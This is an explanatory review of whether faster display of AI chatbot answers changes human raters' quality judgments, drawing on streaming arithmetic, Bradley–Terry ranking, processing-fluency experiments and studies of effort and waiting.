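# Does showing AI answers faster change how human raters judge their quality?

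## How AI outputs reach raters and what "faster" can mean

In human evaluation of AI answers, people score a chatbot's answer or choose between two answers. Developers use these judgments to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to rank them. Raters usually read the answers on a screen, where the text may appear all at once, word by word, or only after a pause. People generally like fast software, but whether timing changes how they rate the same answer is a separate question.

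Showing answers faster could plausibly raise or lower their ratings. Psychologists call the ease with which a person perceives or understands something processing fluency, and this ease can affect how much people like something and whether they judge it to be true or good. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, suggests that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable. But Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remarks that a model can seem less intelligent if it replies too fast, and adds that researchers have not studied well how small changes in an interface affect its users.

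### Scores, comparisons and votes

In the simplest kind of judgment, a rater reads one answer and scores it, say from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). For training, developers more often ask for a comparison, in which the rater sees two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and says which is better. The response scale may have grades, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early projects used eight grades to prevent ties. According to Lambert, developers usually discard the grades before training and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only judged it better than the other one.

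In public voting arenas, volunteers make the same choice. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before learning the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) set the pattern that later arenas follow.

Comparisons then go to one of two uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In an arena, the votes produce a leaderboard. Both uses commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a hidden quality q and sets the chance that A beats B as the logistic function of the difference:

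P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, items of equal quality each win half the time. An item with a quality lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the items on a leaderboard are AI models, whereas the items for a reward model are individual answers, and a neural network computes each answer's quality from the prompt and the text. Training adjusts the network until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In both cases the formula uses only differences in quality, so adding the same constant to every item's quality doesn't change the predictions.

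### Five kinds of speed

"Faster presentation" can mean at least five changes, which different people control and which need not have the same effect.

Exposure duration is how long an item stays visible. If a psychologist flashes a picture for a tenth of a second instead of half a second, the viewer has less time to see what is in it.

Playback rate is how fast a recording plays relative to its normal speed. A minute of speech played at one and a half times normal speed lasts 40 seconds. Playback rate matters for AI systems that talk because a listener cannot look back at earlier words.

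Onset delay is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first word of the answer. Engineers call it time to first token, where a token is a word or part of a word. *DiSCo* (2025) reports that it ranges from hundreds of milliseconds to over ten seconds in current services. The delay is longer when servers are busy and with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply.

Streaming rate is the speed at which words appear once the answer has begun. Chatbots normally send text to the screen as they generate it. The fastest case is all-at-once display, where the whole answer appears in a fraction of a second, as can happen when a service returns a stored answer to a repeated question.

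Rater pace is the time a person spends, or may spend, on one judgment, and it can change even when the display does not. Soltan, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, tracked the eyes of medical students, who read case descriptions at 202 words a minute when asked to understand them and at 471 when asked to skim. Eye movements during skimming were consistent with shallower processing. Some arenas try to screen out hurried votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes passed its checks, which also covered other problems. *SlopBench* (2026), whose visitors pick the sloppier of two texts, also sets a minimum reading time. These rules address careless voting but do not equalise how the two answers appear.

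The time until the last word of an answer appears is the onset delay plus the length of the answer divided by the streaming rate. If a server log records only this total, researchers cannot tell a late start from slow streaming. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used logs of this kind from the French arena in *Worth the Wait?*, and they leave it to future experiments to vary the two parts separately. An experiment that delays the first word does not test the effect of showing the whole text at once, even if both change the total by the same number of seconds.

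### A 300-word answer at three speeds

Chat text stays on the screen after it appears, so a rater can read it later or more than once, whereas a flashed picture disappears before the viewer has finished looking at it.

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) streamed text at 160, 600 and 6,000 words a minute in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, an experiment on AI writing tools. They had planned to use 160, slightly above human typing speed, as the fast condition, but pilot participants found it extremely slow to read along with. They made 160 the slow condition instead, and added 600, a little above reading speed, and 6,000, which approximated the output speed of a commercial model of the time.

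A reasonable estimate of silent reading speed is 250 words a minute. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 Dutch-speaking adults and found an average of 252, with the middle half between 204 and 276. At 250 words a minute, 300 words take 72 seconds to read. The table assumes that the answer starts immediately and that the reader reads it once, in order.

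| Streaming rate (words a minute) | Last word appears after | Words still unread at that moment | Reader finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 112 seconds | almost none | 112 seconds |
| 600 | 30 seconds | 175 | 72 seconds |
| 6,000 | 3 seconds | about 288 | 72 seconds |

When text appears at 160 words a minute, the reader has to wait for it and finishes 40 seconds later than necessary. At 600 words a minute, the text is ahead of the reader from the first line, so a tenfold increase to 6,000 saves this reader no time.

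A stream delays raters only if it is slower than they read, so the crossover point varies with each rater's speed. Zhou and colleagues note that people can skim at two to four times their reading speed. Someone skimming at 1,000 words a minute could get through the answer in 18 seconds, but would have to wait for a stream of 600 words a minute.

When two answers stream side by side at the same time, each at 160 words a minute, a rater who reads the left one as it appears will find the right one complete by the time they turn to it, so they won't notice much of its slow streaming as waiting. Reading both takes about 184 seconds, compared with 144 if the rater never had to wait for text.

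Because streamed text stays on screen, speeding it up gives raters more time to view it, whereas speeding up a flashed picture gives them less. Suppose a rater spends two minutes on each 300-word answer. The last sentence is visible for under eight seconds before the judgment if the text streams at 160 words a minute, and for 117 seconds if it streams at 6,000. A laboratory result about brief exposures therefore cannot be applied to chat text merely because both count as "fast".

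Engineers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Andes*, designed software for serving chatbots on the premise that streaming beyond reading speed does nothing for the user. They took reading speed to be 4.8 tokens a second, roughly 220 words a minute at their conversion of 1.3 tokens to a word. Their measure of user experience compares the moment at which a person actually reads each token with the moment at which they would have read it under ideal delivery:

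Quality of experience = 1 − (total delay over all tokens) / (a normalising total)

The normalising total grows with the length of the answer, so an early delay lowers the measure less in a long reply. The measure is 1 when every token arrives before the reader needs it and 0 when nothing arrives. For the reader at 250 words a minute, it is about 0.73 at the slowest rate in the table and exactly 1 at the other two. Because sending text further ahead of the reader doesn't raise the measure, a server can pause answers that are well ahead and work on other users' answers. On the user's device, a buffer holds back surplus text and releases it at reading speed.

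The premise makes sense for allocating processors, and *TokenFlow* (2025), a later system, still relies on the gap between generation and reading speed. But it also cites evidence that readers notice interruptions when text falls below 12 tokens a second. At the same conversion, that is about 550 words a minute, more than twice the average reading rate, which suggests that people do not simply read word by word at a fixed speed. Even a perfect measure of waiting would not show how speed affects judgments of quality. Liu and colleagues built the ceiling at reading speed into their definition and did not test whether an answer that fills the screen in three seconds seems as good as one that takes thirty.

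### Inflation and distortion

Suppose speed does change how good an answer seems. How much this matters for training and ranking depends on whether it changes all answers alike. Write d for whatever the delivery adds to, or takes from, the rater's impression. The comparison then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((q_A + d_A) − (q_B + d_B)))

Inflation shifts every rating by the same amount, so d_A equals d_B and the paired comparison doesn't change. Distortion raises some answers' ratings more than others, so the shifts don't cancel. For example, an answer that is really better by 0.5 should win 62% of the time, but if delivery gives its rival an advantage of 1, the better answer wins only 38% of the time.

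Showing answers at different speeds can distort ratings, but so can showing them all at the same speed. At 160 words a minute, a 100-word answer takes under 40 seconds to appear in full and a 300-word answer takes almost two minutes, so raters wait much longer for some answers than for others. Faster display might also raise scores more for confident prose than for careful prose. Finding that fast text gets higher average scores doesn't show whether any ranking would change.

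Inflated scores can also mislead. If raters score one model's answers under fast delivery and another's later under slow delivery, the second model may look worse only because its answers arrived more slowly. On a five-point scale, answers already near the top have little room to rise, so a general increase in scores narrows the gaps between good answers. Some arenas also let visitors reject both answers, as *RSI Arena* does with its "both are bad" option. This option asks for an absolute judgment rather than a comparison, so a shift common to both answers could change how often visitors choose it.

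Statisticians can sometimes correct for the distortion that speed causes in ratings. Fang and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the circumstances of each comparison, such as home advantage in sport. A similar term could account for streaming rate or onset delay, provided the arena logs them and each model's speed varies between comparisons. If one model is always fast and another always slow, statisticians cannot separate the effect of speed from the difference in quality using the votes alone.

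### When delivery belongs in the judgment

Speed is a confound when the aim is to measure the quality of the text. This is always true when training a reward model, because a standard reward model receives only the prompt and the text of the answer. If raters gave credit for fast delivery, training can only assign that credit to features of the text that correlate with speed, such as brevity. *BigCodeArena* (2025), an arena for computer code, also treats speed as a confound. Its designers expected users to favour whichever answer appeared or ran first, so the site shows nothing until both models have finished writing and both programs have run. This removes timing differences between the two answers, but it also means that voters, unlike most chatbot users, don't see the answers being written.

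Chen and colleagues argue that if a leaderboard is meant to help people choose a service, its score should reflect how answers are delivered. Someone who uses a chatbot all day has good reason to mark it down for a twenty-second wait. They also point out that blind votes measure this poorly. When both models are slow, the delay cannot change which one wins, and a visitor who loses patience with both can show it only by asking no more questions.

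## What processing-fluency theory and experiments say about display time

Processing-fluency theory gives one reason to expect that timing could change how good the same words seem. Psychologists have tested it mainly with pictures and short statements. In several experiments, people liked pictures more when the pictures stayed on the screen longer, which gives little support for a general preference for speed.

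### From ease to a favourable judgment

According to processing-fluency theory, when an item is easy to process, perhaps because it stands out sharply from its background or because the person has met it before, the person feels this ease, though often only vaguely. They find the feeling mildly pleasant and take it to be a reaction to the item itself, so they judge the item more favourably. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) explains beauty this way, but people also seem to draw on ease when they judge whether a statement is true or a name is familiar. Ease may feel good because it signals progress towards recognising something, or because familiar things are unlikely to be harmful.

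In processing-fluency theory, speed refers to how fast a person processes an item. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*, define objective fluency as fast or accurate mental processing and subjective fluency as the conscious experience of ease. Neither definition includes how fast a screen delivers the item. They class longer presentations as more fluent than shorter ones because a viewer with more time can extract more from a picture.

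Perceptual fluency is how easily someone makes out an item's physical form, which a clear typeface helps. Conceptual fluency is how easily they grasp what it means, which a familiar idea helps. Streaming an answer slowly could plausibly hurt both, since a reader who has to wait for the end of a sentence may lose track of its meaning.

The attribution step can fail. If people notice that their pleasant feeling may come from something irrelevant, they discount it and look for other grounds for their judgment. Winkielman and Fazendeiro (2003), as described by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, tested this by showing people pictures after related or unrelated words. A related word makes the picture easier to process, and people normally like such pictures more. The experimenters also played ambiguous music. The preference disappeared among participants who were told that the music might influence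 how they felt about the pictures, but remained among those told that it might influence how easily things came to mind. People therefore seem to base their judgment on the pleasant feeling rather than the ease itself.

Discounting matters for AI answers because streaming speed is easy to notice. A rater who sees one answer appear slowly and another appear all at once has an obvious explanation for any difference in ease. The theory would then predict a smaller effect than in experiments with hidden manipulations. But the music test suggests that telling raters that speeds vary may not be enough. They might have to suspect that the speed has changed how they feel about the answers.

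### Experiments that varied exposure duration

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three experiments with a total of 109 participants. The third varied how long black-and-white patterns stayed on the screen. Some participants rated how much they liked each pattern, and others rated how much they disliked it. Longer exposure raised liking and lowered disliking, so people were not simply giving higher numbers to patterns they saw more clearly.

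The effect was fairly large by the standards of such experiments. In *The Fluency Amplification Model*, Albrecht and Carbon (2014) later calculated a partial eta squared of 0.24 for liking and 0.22 for disliking. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors. It depends on how consistent an effect is as well as how far the ratings move, so the value can be high even when ratings shift only slightly.

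In a later experiment, Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, looked for the pleasant feeling itself. They showed 22 students pictures of everyday objects for 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds and used electrodes to record activity in the facial muscles. Longer exposure raised activity in the muscle used for smiling but did not change activity in the muscle used for frowning. By the third second, the muscle response no longer differed reliably between durations. Participants rated the pictures 15 seconds after seeing them and still gave higher ratings to those they had seen for longer. When asked afterwards, every participant denied noticing any difference in duration.

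In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) showed participants line drawings of common objects for 100, 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds. They had overlaid the drawings with visual noise because the drawings were so easy to recognise. After each drawing, they displayed random noise for half a second to cut off further processing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each drawing and how easy it had been to process.

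| | Average at 100 milliseconds | Average at 400 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Felt ease, first experiment (55 people) | 4.54 | 5.05 |
| Liking, first experiment | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Felt ease, second experiment (56 people) | 4.53 | 5.19 |
| Liking, second experiment | 3.61 | 3.86 |

Showing drawings for four times as long raised ratings of how easy they felt by about half a point and liking by less than a quarter of a point on average. The partial eta squared for liking was 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the second. People also tended to like drawings more when they found them easier, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.46. This fits the theory, but the correlations could also arise if liking a drawing made it feel easier.

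To separate the feeling of ease from actual ease, Forster and colleagues attached electrodes that recorded nothing and showed participants a fake skin-response curve after two thirds of the drawings. In the first experiment, they told participants that a rising curve meant easy processing. Participants liked drawings more after feedback indicating ease than after feedback indicating difficulty (3.92 against 3.72). In the second experiment, a falling curve was said to mean ease, and the difference shrank to 3.80 against 3.70 and was no longer statistically significant. Believing that something was easy to process may raise liking a little even when the display has not changed.

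Making an item easier to process seems to stop mattering once it is already easy to process. In *The hot fringes of consciousness* (Reber and Schwarz, 2001), 48 people rated the prettiness of circles that contrasted more or less sharply with their background and stayed in view for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. Sharper contrast made the circles seem prettier at short durations but made no difference at ten seconds. Ten seconds is long enough to make out even a faint circle, so contrast no longer made processing easier. Reber and colleagues point out that if people simply preferred contrast, the effect should have persisted at ten seconds, when contrast was easiest to see.

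### What this implies for text

According to processing-fluency theory, the effect of display speed on ratings should depend on whether the delivery makes the answer easier to read, not on speed itself. The results for briefly shown pictures do not imply that fast answers should get worse ratings, because streamed text stays on the screen.

For text, processing-fluency theory predicts that ratings peak when the words appear at close to a comfortable reading pace. At 160 words a minute, most readers have to wait for the text. As the stream approaches a comfortable pace, these interruptions become rarer, so ratings should rise. Beyond that pace, extra speed doesn't make the words easier to read. If it makes reading harder, by pushing lines out of view or distracting the reader with movement, ratings should fall.

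The sharpness of the peak should depend on the interface. If the page stays still and readers can go at their own pace, the peak could flatten into a plateau that extends to showing the whole answer at once. The peak should also come at a faster display speed for someone who skims than for someone who reads every word. These are inferences from the theory, since the experiments above used pictures, not streamed text.

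The shift could also be very small. Forster and colleagues changed ratings by less than a quarter of a point when they quadrupled the exposure time of drawings that viewers saw for less than half a second. A rater can look at every word of a chat answer for as long as they like. If the result with the circles carries over, perceptual ease has little room left to affect the score by the time the rater chooses it.

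The kind of judgment matters too. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) asked 264 online workers to rate 56 trivia statements on six-point scales, either for truth or for how pretty they looked. The statements appeared in high or low contrast, and half paraphrased statements participants had read earlier in the session.

High contrast raised prettiness ratings from 3.44 to 4.44 but raised truth ratings by only a tenth of a point. Repeating the content raised truth ratings by 0.43 points and had no detectable effect on prettiness ratings. The effect size of contrast (partial eta squared) was 0.40 for prettiness and 0.06 for truth. The pattern held in a second experiment with 102 people, who learned which judgment to make only after the statement had disappeared. Contrast shifted their prettiness ratings by 1.28 points and their truth ratings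 by 0.24.

Most of the evidence on exposure duration concerns liking for patterns and drawings. Judging whether an answer is correct is closer to judging truth, so display time should affect it less than a general impression of the answer. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people may rely on a less relevant kind of processing ease when they have nothing better to use. A rater who cannot check an answer's facts may be in that position.

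Ease is only one of several reasons people like complex material. Forster (2015) reports in *Feeling the fluency* that people liked ambiguous artworks more than unambiguous ones when they had enough time to explore the ambiguity, and that they liked faces less as fluency increased. An answer of several hundred words is also complex, and a rater may value a demanding explanation more than an easy one. Winkielman and Cacioppo accept that people sometimes prefer faster presentations, and attribute this to boredom and other factors outside the theory.

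### Ease as an amplifier

Most fluency experiments used neutral or mildly pleasant items. Albrecht and Carbon noticed that this leaves two explanations open. Ease of processing might make everything seem better, or it might strengthen whatever reaction an item already provokes. Either effect would make pleasant items seem better.

To tell them apart, they showed 35 people 60 photographs that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Each photograph appeared for one second. Just before it, an outline appeared for seven milliseconds that matched either that photograph or a different one. A matching outline speeds up recognition, so the experiment varied ease of recognition without varying exposure duration. On a six-point scale, matching outlines raised ratings of the most pleasant photographs from 4.99 to 5.08 and lowered ratings of the most unpleasant from 1.68 to 1.60. Ratings of neutral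 photographs did not change reliably.

This is weak evidence for amplification. The differences were less than a tenth of a point, and none would remain significant after the usual correction for testing five groups of photographs. In a second experiment with 39 people, the outline lasted 100 milliseconds and each photograph stayed on screen until the participant responded. Ease again raised ratings of the most pleasant photographs, but it did not lower ratings of the most unpleasant. Albrecht and Carbon suggest that participants discounted the ease, because 28 of the 39 reported seeing the outlines. If they are right, amplification may also be weak when raters can plainly see how fast text appears.

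Reber and colleagues offer another explanation for why ease might make bad items seem worse. They argue that making an unpleasant picture easier to see also makes its unpleasant content clearer, which can outweigh the pleasure of easy processing. Albrecht and Carbon intended their longer outline to test this idea, since it should have made the content more accessible and the drop for unpleasant photographs larger. Instead, the drop disappeared. The idea remains plausible for text, though, because a rater who can read a bad answer without interruption may find its mistakes more easily.

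Amplification would have different consequences for rankings from a general bonus. Let q be the quality that a rater perceives, measured from the point at which they feel neither favourable nor unfavourable. Suppose that easy delivery multiplies q by 1 + k. If both answers arrive equally easily, the chance that A wins becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + k)(q_A − q_B))

With k = 0.5, an answer with a lead of 0.5 wins 68% of comparisons instead of 62%. The better answer still wins more often, and the gap on the leaderboard widens.

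If only A arrives easily, its advantage depends on how good the answers are. When two answers have the same k and are equally good (q = 1), A's impression rises to 1.5 and it wins 62% of the time, but when they are equally bad (q = −1), A's impression falls to −1.5 and it wins 38% of the time. A general bonus would help A in both cases, so researchers could test for amplification by varying ease separately for good and bad answers. Average ratings over a set of mostly good answers would not distinguish amplification from a general bonus.

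Fluency amplifies the impression an answer makes, which may differ from its quality. A persuasive answer with a hidden error makes a good impression, so making it easier to process would raise its ratings.

### Learned meanings of difficulty

People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Normally they are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read or that they have seen before. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by Unkelbach (2007) in which participants first saw false statements in high contrast, which is easier to read, and true ones in low contrast. Participants then judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, because they applied what they had learned about contrast to repetition.

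People seem not to transfer what they have learned about one source of ease to another when they can tell the two apart. Silva and colleagues (2016), whose work Vogel and colleagues also describe, used similar training but then varied contrast and repetition at the same time. Participants now treated high contrast as a sign of falsehood but still treated repetition as a sign of truth.

Regular chatbot users could pick up such an association. They may come to treat a slow stream as a good sign if slow models have usually given them better answers, or as a bad sign if slow answers have mostly come from overloaded or weak services. On the evidence from Silva and colleagues, either lesson would probably apply to visible delivery speed but not to every kind of difficulty, such as dense prose. Learning that slow answers are better differs from the effort heuristic, in which people value a thing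 more because it seems to have taken more work, though both would favour slower answers.

Fluency theory is harder to test if ease can count for or against an item depending on past experience, because almost any result would then fit some version of the theory. To make a firm prediction, researchers would need to measure what raters believe about speed before showing them any answers.

### How well the findings have replicated

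Experiments by Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, by Winkielman and Cacioppo, and by Forster and colleagues all found that exposure duration affected how much people liked briefly shown pictures. However, the samples were small, and the studies come from only two research groups, one of which includes Winkielman in both of its studies. Forster and colleagues also analysed only participants who believed the fake feedback, which excluded 8 people in the first experiment and 40 in the second. These exclusions matter more for the feedback result than for the effect of duration, which did not depend on what participants believed about the electrodes.

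The supposed mechanism, that easy processing feels good, is less certain. Forster's later work found that people could report how easy a picture had been to process, but unlike the smile-muscle study, it found no clear physiological reaction to ease. People may experience ease more as information about their own thinking than as pleasure. Forster also notes that rival models still differ on whether the experience is positive in itself.

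Results on discounting also conflict. The music experiment and earlier work by Bornstein and D'Agostino on repeated exposure support it. But Forster and colleagues cite two studies that failed to find it, and their own participants relied on ease even when the feedback drew attention to it. Raters may therefore not correct for speed just because they can see it.

Effects of visual ease on judgments of truth have also replicated, but they are small. Both experiments by Vogel and colleagues found that people believed high-contrast statements slightly more. The evidence for amplification is weaker because it rests mainly on one experiment, and the follow-up did not reproduce its central result. The direction of the effect is well supported for pictures that people see only briefly, but that is only weak reason to expect a noticeable effect on answers that people can read at leisure.

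### Predictions for each kind of speed

The table shows what three versions of the theory predict when each kind of speed increases and the content stays the same. Under "pleasant ease", ease raises ratings. Under "amplification", ease strengthens existing reactions. Under "difficulty as a good sign", raters have learned to associate difficulty with quality. The experiments above directly support only one entry, the prediction under pleasant ease that shorter exposure lowers ratings. The other entries are inferences.

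Hurrying raters can change both how easy an answer feels to process and how much that ease affects their ratings. Forster argues that people rely on ease more when they are uncertain or have to decide quickly.

| What becomes faster | Pleasant ease | Amplification | Difficulty as a good sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure duration (shorter) | Lower ratings | Good and bad items move closer together | Higher ratings |
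| Playback rate (higher) | Lower ratings once speech is hard to follow | Good and bad speech move closer together once it is hard to follow | Higher ratings once speech is hard to follow |
| Onset delay (shorter) | No direct change, since the text is no easier to read | No direct change | No change, unless raters have learned to value the wait itself |
| Streaming rate (higher, up to all-at-once display) | Higher ratings up to reading pace, then level, or lower if the text becomes hard to follow | Good and bad answers move apart up to reading pace, then no further | Lower ratings up to reading pace, then level |
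| Rater pace (less time per judgment) | Lower ratings if hurry makes reading hard, and a larger advantage for easy texts | Unclear, since hurry reduces ease but makes it count for more | Higher ratings for difficult texts |

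## Experiments on waiting as a sign of effort or of weakness

Fluency theory is about how easily a reader takes in an answer. On a rival account, people treat time as information about how the answer was produced. They could take a long wait as a sign that the system put in a lot of work or that it is struggling. The experiments behind this account mostly used paintings, flight searches and forecasts. In many of them, participants only read how long something had taken. When participants did wait, the result appeared all at once at the end, so of the kinds of speed, onset delay is the closest match.

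### Hours of work as a clue to quality

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) used a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour to test the effort heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by how much work seems to have gone into it. According to the website Big Think, the researchers told half the participants in the poem experiment that the poem had taken 4 hours to write and the other half that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it.

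In the painting experiment, as described in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020), each participant judged two paintings by the same artist. One group was told that she had spent 18 hours on the first and 4 on the second, and the other group was told the reverse. People gave higher ratings to whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. *Do we overvalue the difficult?*, a 2003 summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that the effect was strongest when quality was hard to judge by other means.

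The painting result has held up better than the poem result. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. According to FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The effort heuristic*, their first attempt supported the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised attempt at the poem gave mixed results. The experiments' designs may explain the difference. Eighteen hours looks long next to four, but someone told only that a poem took 18 hours has to know how long poems usually take to judge whether that is long. An arena vote is closer to the painting experiment, because the voter can compare the speeds of two answers.

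People also don't always believe that effort makes things better. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only the order in which participants judged the work's quality and the artist's talent. Participants drew different conclusions from the artist's effort depending on which belief they had in mind.

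### Showing the work during a wait

Users waiting for a website usually see little evidence of the work it is doing. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested what happens when a site displays that work. They built a copy of a travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Some got results instantly. The rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds, either with only a progress bar or with a progress bar and a changing list of the airline sites the service was "searching" and the fares it had "found". Everyone saw the same flights in the results.

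Participants rated the service's value on a seven-point scale that combined its quality, whether they would use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. The average was 5.36 with the display of work and 4.96 without it. The display raised ratings at every waiting time, but ratings tended to fall as the wait grew. Because the experimenters fitted the same animation into each wait, participants who waited longer didn't see any more work.

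In a second experiment, 118 people used two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. Buell and Norton use the term "labour illusion" for this tendency to value a service more when it shows its work, even though the results are the same.

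The live display did more than show people how much work the site was doing. In a third experiment, with 143 people, one group read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. This group guessed that the service had searched 53 sites on average, while people who watched the live display guessed 28. Yet the group that read the list valued the service less, at 4.49 compared with 5.13. A fourth experiment, with 116 people, compared searches of 3 and 36 sites and found that the number had no reliable effect on how much people valued the service.

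Buell and Norton think the display makes people feel that the company is trying hard for them, and that people value the service more in return. Participants' ratings of effort and gratitude fitted this explanation. But they gave those ratings after rating the service's value, so already liking the service may have led them to rate effort and gratitude higher.

A fifth experiment used a simulated dating site, where 280 people each received a supposedly ideal match with an attractive, average or unattractive photograph. The table shows how much they valued the service.

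| Photograph | Instant | 15 seconds, progress bar | 15 seconds, work displayed | 30 seconds, progress bar | 30 seconds, work displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 3.34 | 3.05 | 4.06 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Unattractive | 3.24 | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.10 |

Displaying the work made the service seem worse when the match was disappointing. This resembles the way ease amplifies judgments, although here the cause is visible effort. The harm is better established than the benefit, because the drop from 3.24 to 2.47 was statistically significant, while the rise from 3.34 to 4.06 fell just short of significance. The experiment suggests that visible work could widen the gap between the ratings of good and bad AI answers.

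In all five experiments, participants answered questions about the service, whereas a rater of AI answers judges the result. Buell and Norton report similar findings when they use only the question about quality, but that question was also about the service, and no participants rated how good the flights were.

### Why a slow algorithm loses trust

Across seven studies with 1,928 people, Efendić and colleagues varied how long a prediction had taken and asked how accurate it seemed. In the first two studies, participants imagined working as university admissions officers or sales staff and received advice from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read short descriptions of how quickly the prediction had come, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". Participants trusted colleagues more when they were slow and algorithms more when they were fast.

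The third study, with 486 people, tested why. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of a colleague's prediction at 3.34 when it was fast and 4.85 when it was slow. For an algorithm's prediction, the ratings were 4.91 when it was fast and 4.69 when it was slow. Predicting sales was difficult for a human according to 81% of participants, and easy for an algorithm according to 79%. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they linked effort to a better prediction only for the colleague.

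This explains why people don't trust an algorithm more when it is slow, but not why they trust it less. If people don't judge an algorithm's accuracy by its effort, extra effort shouldn't change its rating. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but leave that question to future research.

In the sixth study, participants said how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group of 50 people, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. The difference therefore seems to come mostly from slow predictions reducing trust in the algorithm, rather than fast ones increasing it.

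Two studies used real forecasts of English football matches. In one, 236 people saw either 12 fast or 12 slow predictions. The gap in perceived quality between the two groups grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last, which suggests that people need some experience to judge whether an algorithm is slow. In the other, 200 people saw each prediction's response time, roughly 1 to 3 seconds for fast predictions and 11 to 13 for slow ones. They picked three predictions that would earn them a small bonus if correct, and 63.5% of their picks were fast. American participants, who knew less about the league, favoured fast predictions more strongly than British ones did.

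Although other experiments found that slow algorithms lose trust, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They had in mind algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. Efendić and colleagues also report a supplementary study in which people thought slow predictions from both humans and algorithms were more accurate when the source had only average expertise. Speed made no difference for expert sources.

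### The right amount of thought

People don't always prefer humans who take longer to decide either. In *Thought Calibration*, Kupor, Tormala and colleagues (2014) proposed that observers want the amount of thought to match the difficulty of the decision. In their first experiment, 116 students read about a shopper, Ted, choosing between two microwave ovens. The ovens differed only in colour in the easy version and had different, hard-to-compare features in the difficult one. Ted took either 30 seconds or almost ten minutes.

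The second experiment used blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. The 101 participants watched a player take another card on a total of 5, which is obviously safe, or on 15, which could lose the game. The descriptions mentioned how hard the player thought but not how long the player took.

In the third experiment, 347 people waited for a fictitious partner called Mark to choose between the same ovens. The screen advanced automatically after 15 or 90 seconds. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

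| | Difficult, more thought | Difficult, less thought | Easy, more thought | Easy, less thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of Ted's decision | 4.92 | 3.84 | 4.70 | 5.16 |
| Willingness to follow the blackjack player's advice | 4.17 | 2.64 | 3.25 | 4.30 |
| Willingness to follow Mark's advice | 4.27 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 4.38 |

More thought helped with difficult decisions and hurt with easy ones, though the second effect was weaker and, for Ted, not statistically significant. Kupor and colleagues suggest that people may slightly prefer more thought in general.

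The third experiment is the most relevant to waiting for an AI, because participants experienced the delay and nobody told them what it meant. But they could study the ovens only while Mark was deciding. Participants who had 15 seconds for a difficult comparison may have thought Mark was hasty because they hadn't had time to compare the ovens themselves. The equivalent for chat text would be hiding an answer before the rater has finished reading it.

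### Combining difficulty and visible work

The findings on websites and algorithms conflict less than they seem to. In both sets of experiments, people rated machines lower for unexplained delays. The travel site did badly when people saw only a progress bar while they waited, and participants in the forecasting studies were told how long StatCast took but not what it was doing. The sites did well only when they showed people the work being done during the wait.

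Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because participants could not see the human forecasters or the painter working either, and more time still improved ratings of their work. People may assume that a slow person is thinking but need evidence before they assume the same of a slow program.

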